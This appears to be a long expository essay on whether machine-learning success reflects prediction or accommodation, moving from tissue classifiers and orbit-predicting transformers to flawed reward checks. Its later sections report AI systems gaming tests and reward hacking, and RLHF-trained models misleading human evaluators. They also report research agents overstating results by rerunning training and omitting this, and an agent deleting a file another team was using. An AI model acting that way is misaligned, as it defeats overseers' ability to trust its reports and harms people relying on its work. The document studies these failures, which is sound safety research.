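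The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a 19th-century dispute over whether predictions deserve extra weight. William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, so any theory that did had to be true. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the "ignorant vulgar". Many philosophers now take a middle position, that a correct prediction is a sign of some other virtue.

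Patrick Maher's coin-flip example suggests why predicting results might be better evidence of a reliable method than fitting known ones. One person watches 99 flips, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down predictions for 100 flips before anyone flips the coin, gets the first 99 right, and has also predicted heads for the last. Both make the same forecast for the 100th flip, but the second person deserves far more trust because she almost certainly has a reliable method.

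Data can be good evidence for a hypothesis that was built to fit them. Colin Howson imagined someone who draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and uses the share of black tickets drawn to estimate the share in the urn. The draws support this estimate well, but the person had only one number to estimate. A neural network has millions of adjustable weights and can fit accidental patterns in its training data, so developers test it on examples they kept out of training.

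### The tissue classifier

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ask whether success on such examples counts as prediction in White's sense. They treat training as the counterpart of constructing a theory because it selects one setting of the weights from all those the network's design allows. They therefore count a correct output as an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and as a prediction otherwise.

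Researchers trained a small image classifier to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using tissue images from one Dutch hospital. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model rates a random cancerous image as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from another hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

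Pizzochero and Ratti argue that correct answers on the unseen slides from the first hospital are accommodations. Training selects a model for the patterns it picks up, not for individual images, and new images from the same hospital contain the same patterns. These include the hospital's staining as well as the look of cancer, and a model that relied on the staining would do just as well on the new images. Images from the other hospital share only some of the patterns, so a correct answer there is partly a prediction.

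To measure how large that part is, they used the network's internal representation of each image, a list of 512 numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Their prediction score is

S = (average distance to the k nearest training images) ÷ √2

which runs from 0, for an image that coincides with training images, to 1, for one that has nothing in common with them. With k set to 10, the median score for correct answers at the second hospital was 0.11, and for wrong answers 0.19. The model was also less confident about correct answers with higher scores. Pizzochero and Ratti found similarly low scores, with a median of 0.17, when ESM-2, a much larger model of proteins, correctly filled in missing parts of proteins added to a database five years after its training data ended. They conclude that most correct outputs of AI models are closer to accommodation than to prediction.

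The score seems a poor basis for such a general conclusion, because it measures distance in the network's own representation. A classifier that had learned exactly what cancer looks like and ignored everything else would place cancerous images from every hospital at nearly the same point. Its correct answers would score close to 0 and count as accommodations, even though it had learned what its designers hoped. A low score can mean either that the new case resembles the old ones or that the model has correctly ignored the differences.

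General relativity raises a similar worry, since the data available to Einstein already reflected the structure of gravity that bends starlight. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that principles as well as data guided the choice of theory. One was the equivalence principle, which treats the effects of gravity and acceleration as locally the same. Part of the theory's prediction about starlight comes from such principles, whereas an AI model's answers depend almost entirely on patterns in its training data.

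Their account creates a dilemma for the no-miracles argument as Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel apply it to AI. If success means only strictly novel predictions, AI models have almost no success for the argument to explain. If it also includes performing well at a second hospital, most of that success is accommodation, which selection explains without assuming that the model is correct.

The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. As Leplin's tennis example showed, selection can explain why we have a successful model without explaining what makes it succeed. Dellsén likewise notes that a theory can be built to fit the data and also be correct. But Pizzochero and Ratti are right about which tests are informative. The 0.98 figure is compatible with a model that relies heavily on one hospital's stain, and the 0.94 figure makes that much less likely.

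### A model that predicts orbits

Tissue has no simple law against which to compare what a network has learned, but planetary motion does. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's theory.

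Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

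The researchers then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another, as when someone sees three points in a row and assumes the next will lie on the same line. A learner that had acquired Newtonian mechanics should fill gaps using the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the "state" of the system.

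For the probe, the researchers created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Each example paired an orbit with a number calculated from its state by a simple formula that differed between datasets. They trained a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and gave all 100 copies the same new orbits. For each pair of orbits, they measured how similar the copies' outputs were. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple program that received the true state.

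The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state. If the transformer relied on the state, the copies would have given similar outputs for pairs of orbits that the oracle treated alike.

A more direct test was to train the transformer to predict forces. It did this poorly. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies:

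| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted forces |
|---|---|
| True law | F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r² |
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas do not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions follow a law.

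Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the safer conclusion is that the predicted forces obey no simple law. All five formulas came from the same trained model, and a search for a short formula will return an arbitrary one when no short formula fits the numbers.

A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a model given only positions can hardly infer that mass. This might also make the test seem unfair, so the researchers included two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its force predictions implied F ∝ m₁ ÷ e^r, which is simpler but still wrong.

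Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did mostly poorly on a related test. Each was given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Newton's law was surely in their training text, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The result therefore suggests that the models failed to recognise where the law applied, not that they hadn't learned it.

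### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues found a hint that networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello learn which moves are legal rather than exactly where the pieces are. They trained several networks on records of games, and the transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. Different boards can allow the same moves, however, and on new tasks the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong while the set of legal moves on its board was still exactly right.

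A network rewarded only for the next move does not need to distinguish two boards that allow the same moves, just as the animal in the salty water example did not need to tell too little salt from too much.

The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. On the probe, the transformer trained on games was no better than an untrained one at giving the same output for the same board, and worse at giving different outputs for different boards. But when both were trained to predict which player had more pieces, the one trained on games reached 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. The probe evidently misses some of what carries over to new tasks. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that found a representation of the board state inside an Othello network. Altering that representation changed the network's moves to match,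 even for boards unlike any in training.

### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the network has no information about which bins are close together, so it has to learn this from examples, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed coordinates from the trained network's representations of the tokens, the reconstruction accounted for about 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

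They therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With these inputs, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to cope with its own errors. With this change and the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins.

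The network still did not become Newtonian. Liu and colleagues looked for physical quantities in its internal activity with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of the activity reproduces a given quantity. What they found depended on how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
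| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

R² is the share of variation accounted for, so 1 is a perfect fit. With a long history, the network could fit an ellipse to the positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it had too little to fit an ellipse that way, but two are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

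Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.98, −0.20), and now it is at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20). The sun's pull shifts it by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, to (0.98, 0.20), which is the next point on the circle.

The formula also makes the result with two positions less surprising. The acceleration is the only part of the answer that the network cannot get by continuing a straight line, so an accurate network must compute something very close to the force. The task was also easier than the original one, because every simulated sun had the same mass. Linear probes show that the force is present in the network, but not that the network would use it on a new task.

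The comparison is still valuable because both networks predict well but represent different things. Longer histories gave more accurate predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who selected models only by accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore choose the Kepler-like network and discard the force-based, Newton-like one. The two networks' predictions should differ in conditions such as a passing star pulling the planet off its ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newton-like network would do better in unfamiliar conditions.

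The restriction to two positions, not accuracy on familiar cases, determined which picture the network acquired. The researchers imposed it because they knew that in Newtonian mechanics the future depends only on the present state. The restriction played much the same role as the principles that guided Einstein. Without Newton's theory, nobody would have known to impose it or to look for forces inside the network. This is a small, controlled example of Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives.

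### When success requires an accurate model

Under some conditions, success does guarantee an accurate model. Richens and Everitt proved one such result for agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve some outcome. They describe the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. A shift changes one or more of these variables, for example by fixing a variable at some value or adding a constant to it. A shift can also be a random mixture of such changes.

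The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its payoff, just as a doctor's diagnosis does not change the patient's illness. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. The agent is told which shift has occurred. Its regret, δ, is the largest gap between its average payoff and the best possible average payoff.

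If the regret stays within δ under every such shift, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model in almost all environments. This model covers every variable that affects the payoff and describes which variables influence which and with what probabilities. Its errors shrink to zero as δ does, though it may omit weak causal links when δ is above zero.

The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and never states how likely the lamp is to be on normally. We tell the agent that the lamp has been left alone with probability q and otherwise switched off. If the agent bets on "on" only when q is above 0.625, it is acting as though the lamp is normally on 80% of the time, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. By asking enough questions of this kind, we can recover the whole model.

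Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two possible actions. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. A goal may consist of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must satisfy

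P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

for every such goal. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.7 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if n is 100 and about 0.02 if n is 1,000. The idea is similar to the lamp example. The agent must choose between a goal that requires an action to work at most k times in a long series of attempts and a goal that requires it to work more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches between the goals shows how often the action works.

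In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they cannot fully see.

Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent only has to achieve single-step goals, even perfect performance places no useful limits on the probabilities, so longer goals are essential.

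### Why the orbit model is not a counterexample

The orbit model does not meet the conditions of either theorem, since it chooses no actions and pursues no goals. It succeeded at one task, predicting undisturbed orbits, in solar systems drawn from the same range as those in training. Nobody showed that it could still predict orbits after someone altered the sun's mass or pushed a planet, and it failed when it had to learn about forces. Both theorems show that broad success requires an accurate model, so they imply nothing about a system that succeeds only narrowly. The result for single-step goals is the closest comparison, but it also concerns agents.

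The papers also use "world model" to mean different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to many kinds of system, and that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. For Richens and colleagues, it is an estimate of what happens next given the current state and an action. A network that continues ellipses accurately comes close to meeting this definition for undisturbed orbits, which involve no actions. Vafa and colleagues also require that the network use Newton's quantities when it learns something new.

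Even an agent that met the 2025 theorem's conditions might lack a causal understanding of its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that knows how two variables change together over time can plan perfectly without knowing which one affects the other at any given moment. It needs that knowledge only when someone intervenes on one of them. Success under altered conditions is therefore better evidence of causal understanding than success at new goals in the same conditions.

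Both theorems also concern information that someone could extract from an agent's choices. They do not prove that the agent uses a world model to plan, or that anyone could find one by looking inside the agent.

A language model that answers unseen competition problems is more like the orbit model than like these agents, because the problems, though new, come from a familiar kind of source and each needs one answer. An agent that completes long software projects in unfamiliar code comes closer to meeting the theorems' conditions, although real software is not a small, fixed environment and nobody can test every shift or goal. The theorems also don't imply that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it a reason to learn their causal structure, but it cannot learn that structure if its training data are compatible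 with more than one.

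## What training teaches when the check accepts wrong answers

In the cases so far, the rewarded answer was correct, however the model reached it. But when a check accepts wrong answers, training can favour false answers, unfinished tasks and programs that don't work. Instrumentalists have as much reason to object to this as realists do, because a wrong answer that passes a check isn't even a reliable tool.

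### Rewards for guessing

Grading can teach a model to give wrong answers even if the grader never marks a wrong answer as correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep making things up partly because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero.

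The remedy is to make errors cost something. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. Suppose we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t. Setting c to t ÷ (1 − t) achieves this, because the average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should say that it doesn't know.

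Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and gets 4 right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty, the guesser wins 64 to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the model that abstained still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Their argument is mainly about the tests developers compete on, but it applies equally to an outcome reward. In the theorem about sound reasoning, we can replace "sound" with "guesses" and "unsound" with "admits ignorance". Admitting ignorance never earns the reward, so guessing has a positive expected advantage even if only one guess in twenty is right.

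The errors begin before grading. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to imitate text will invent facts, especially rare ones. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there exactly once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Right-or-wrong rewards then do nothing to discourage inventing facts.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes having the model state its confidence along with its answer, and adding a Brier score to the reward. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, while one given with 20% confidence loses 0.04. The expected loss is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the reward favours stating low confidence when the model is guessing. In the paper's experiments, this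 reward improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy.

Both remedies depend on a grader that recognises wrong answers. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but the grader accepts 40% of wrong answers. An answer with probability p of being right is then marked right with probability p + 0.4(1 − p), which exceeds 0.75 whenever p is above about 0.58. The model would learn to answer when it is about 58% sure rather than 75%, and a confidence score trained with this grader would estimate the chance that an answer is accepted rather than the chance that it is right.

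### Human judges

In 2024 the most popular way to refine a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and its scores become the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards for this task, one based on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on the public's preferences among chatbot answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed the two easiest available tests. This check imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per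 program in a pilot study.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer in the reading task. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own test cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
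| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, public preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

They spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they had not become careless. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests. Some of their wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

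When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and the time limits were tight, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models or about experts who have a whole afternoon.

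### Model judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, because people can't assess millions of attempts. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 records of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people had labelled each record as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases it was right 69.7% of the time, about as often as a judge that called every attempt a failure would be. Across all the judges, wrongly accepted attempts outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and among the strongest judges by about two to one. Some of the wrongly accepted attempts may have had a correct answer, because an attempt counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified its answer on the computer.

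The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing the judges different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that stopped early and said it had finished was therefore likely to pass. Failed attempts were also much longer than successful ones, and Sun and colleagues note that length itself makes an attempt harder to verify.

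Even with a judge that is 90% accurate, training can reinforce more failures than successes if the agent rarely succeeds. The best judge accepted 91% of successes and 11% of failures. If an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks, such a judge would reward about 46 successes and 6 failures. If the agent completes only 10, the judge would reward about 9 successes and 10 failures. This is the base-rate problem again, and it is worst on the tasks the agent fails most often, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

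Using several judges helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best one alone.

### Reward hacking

A confident tone doesn't change the result when a program runs tests, but the program checks only what its author thought to check, so reward hacking is still possible.

Reported rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0%, for two Claude models, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini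 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such figures into a single rate, because studies differ in what they count as a hack and how much opportunity they give a model to cheat. Comparing related models on the same test is more informative. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had a hacking rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the same model family with reinforcement learning. This suggests the reinforcement learning encouraged hacking, though it is only one pair of models.

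Small training experiments show hacking as it develops. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked how often models really solved a task and how much reward they earned. Only some of the models learned to cheat, and in those, cheating began as real success levelled off or fell. This resembles the earlier calculation in which a shortcut overtakes sound reasoning, except that here real success can fall while the reward keeps rising.

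The models that did learn to cheat also cheated on other programming tasks, though less often on harder ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that three models playing a series of games were much more likely to cheat after cheating earlier in the same series, and that two other models never cheated. Part of the increase is unsurprising, because a model can remember a flaw it found in an earlier game.

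Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat that agents saw, the rate was lower, at 34%.

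The more serious worry is that a model that learns to cheat on tests will misbehave in other ways. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that reward hacking could generalise to deception, sabotage of research and autonomous cyberattacks. There is more direct evidence that reward hacking spreads between programming tasks, because the models in the experiments above carried much the same behaviour from one task to another.

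### Overstated research reports

Research is hard to check automatically, because nobody knows the answer in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

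Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement, but both models reported inflated results. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a worthless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level, so selecting that run makes the method appear to work.

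The models' records show that both recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also made old ideas look new by barely acknowledging earlier work. Owen and Bye consider the reruns likely to be reward hacking, though they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

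Few of the statements in the write-ups were false. The write-ups misled by leaving things out, so checking each sentence would have missed the problem. The researchers caught it by reading the models' records and comparing scores at similar training times. This was feasible for a few projects but would be far too slow for a training run with millions of attempts.

### Whether better checks would solve the problem

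All these errors come from a gap between what a check accepts and what its designers want, and there is good evidence that closing the gap helps. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' models misled people far less after training on actual correctness, and a penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. Gray Swan's figures also show that some current models rarely cheat, at least in scenarios designed to reveal cheating.

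Improving a check tends to leave the flaws that are hardest to find, and training gives a model many chances to find them. DeepSeek's training run, for example, produced about 5.3 million solutions, so a flaw that the model found once in a million attempts would have appeared about five times.

A model would probably never learn to rely on most flaws that rare, just as Clay and colleagues' smaller model never learned to produce its film line. The risk is greater on problems that the model can't solve correctly, because any rewarded attempt must then come from a flaw. If eight of sixteen attempts earn the reward, each of those eight has an advantage of 1. If only one does, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, so training reinforces it almost four times as strongly.

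This may help explain a result from *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). On a programming test designed so that the answers could not leak, nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where the answers did leak. If so, fixing a check does not by itself undo what a model learned from the old one.

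Developers can also add a monitor that penalises the cheating it detects. But cheats it misses still earn full reward, so training may replace detectable cheats with undetectable ones. To try to avoid this, Hu and colleagues leave detected cheats unpenalised and direct what the model learns from them into a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. This also prevented some cheats that the monitor could not detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

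It is also hard to know whether a repair has worked. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually detect reward hacking by having people or language models inspect the results, which can be unreliable in both cases. Efroni instead plants flaws and uses a program to detect when a model exploits them. This method counts exploits of the planted flaws reliably, but a model that avoids those flaws might still exploit one that nobody has noticed.

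Many tasks have no good check. Producing reliable labels for OSReward's 1,019 records took about 800 hours of human work. Developers could put that much work into a test set, but they couldn't label every attempt during training that carefully. They can train only on tasks with reliable checks, but then they have to rely on the resulting habits carrying over to work such as research and writing.

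Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, argue that even with a perfect grader, a model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. With such a grader, this would look the same as doing the task properly unless the model thought that nobody was grading it or that the grader rewarded something else.

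To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders favour a particular programming style while the company's leadership favours another, and the second copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

grader gap = rate of the first style in copy 1 − rate of the first style in copy 2

If one copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the other does so in 20%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. The researchers measured this gap at several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew as the run went on, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

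In a similar experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise late in the training run than early on. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), proposes that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause. The trend fits that explanation, but it comes from four stages of one run, and the released model also had safety training.

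## Whether checking steps and proofs closes the gap

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so an obvious remedy is to reward good steps as well. Researchers first used human readers and models trained as graders to check the steps, and more recently have used programs that check formal proofs.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K's grade-school problems. The researchers trained one version of their 70-billion-parameter model on final answers, by having it write many solutions to each training question and then training it to imitate those that reached the correct answer. They trained another version to imitate solutions written by people, so its training covered every step. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test question, and either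 a majority vote or a grader (a second model that scores solutions) picked one. For each system, people read 200 of the chosen solutions that had correct answers and marked any wrong steps.

| What the model learned from | What picked the solution | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
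| Final answers | Grader trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from the grader trained on answers | The same grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers, but more of them came with bad steps. One question asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, but justified the last multiplication by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The percentages in the last column are rough. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it counted only solutions both readers faulted, and 31.7% if it counted every solution either reader faulted.

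The grader trained on answers learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its judgments of individual steps still matched people's 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the agreement with people may depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers. That is a fair assumption for grade-school problems but not for Olympiad problems, where ProcessBench's expert readers found wrong steps in up to half of the solutions with correct answers.

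In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) then tried harder problems and far more labels. They had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. A grader trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60, and if one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.06. On recent exam questions that the models could not have seen, the solution this grader ranked highest out of 100 had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two graders were trained on different solutions, but the one trained on step labels also did better in a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same solutions.

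These scores measure only whether final answers are correct, so they show that checking steps helps find correct answers, not that the chosen solutions were sound. Lightman and colleagues also did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the grader, which would have been a much harder test of the grader. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that models trained against step graders can exploit the graders' flaws without reasoning any better.

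Since then, according to *PRO-Step* (2026), researchers have replaced many of the human labels with automatic ones, and some graders now write out their reasons before giving a verdict. A common way to label a step automatically is to have a model finish the solution from that point several times. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This partly turns the process reward back into an outcome reward. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 is an invalid step, but it would get a perfect score because it leaves 1/4, which is the right answer. Step graders may also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a finding that they often did badly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and worse than language models simply asked to criticise each step.

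### Training on graded proofs

DeepSeek avoided trained graders for its R1 model because of reward hacking, but many mathematical problems require a proof and have no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company later trained a model on grades for whole proofs.

They began with the grader. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader wrote a list of problems with each proof and then a score, for which it earned

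reward = 1 − |grader's score − mathematicians' score|

This reward had a loophole. If a proof deserved 0 because of a false lemma, a grader that invented some other flaw and gave it 0 still earned full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to judge whether the problems the first grader listed were real and justified its score, and they multiplied the first grader's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. But the second grader had also supplied part of the training reward, so the rise in its ratings is weak evidence that invented flaws became rarer.

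The model that writes proofs also has to grade its own work. Leaving out a requirement about format, its reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − grader's score|) × quality of its self-assessment

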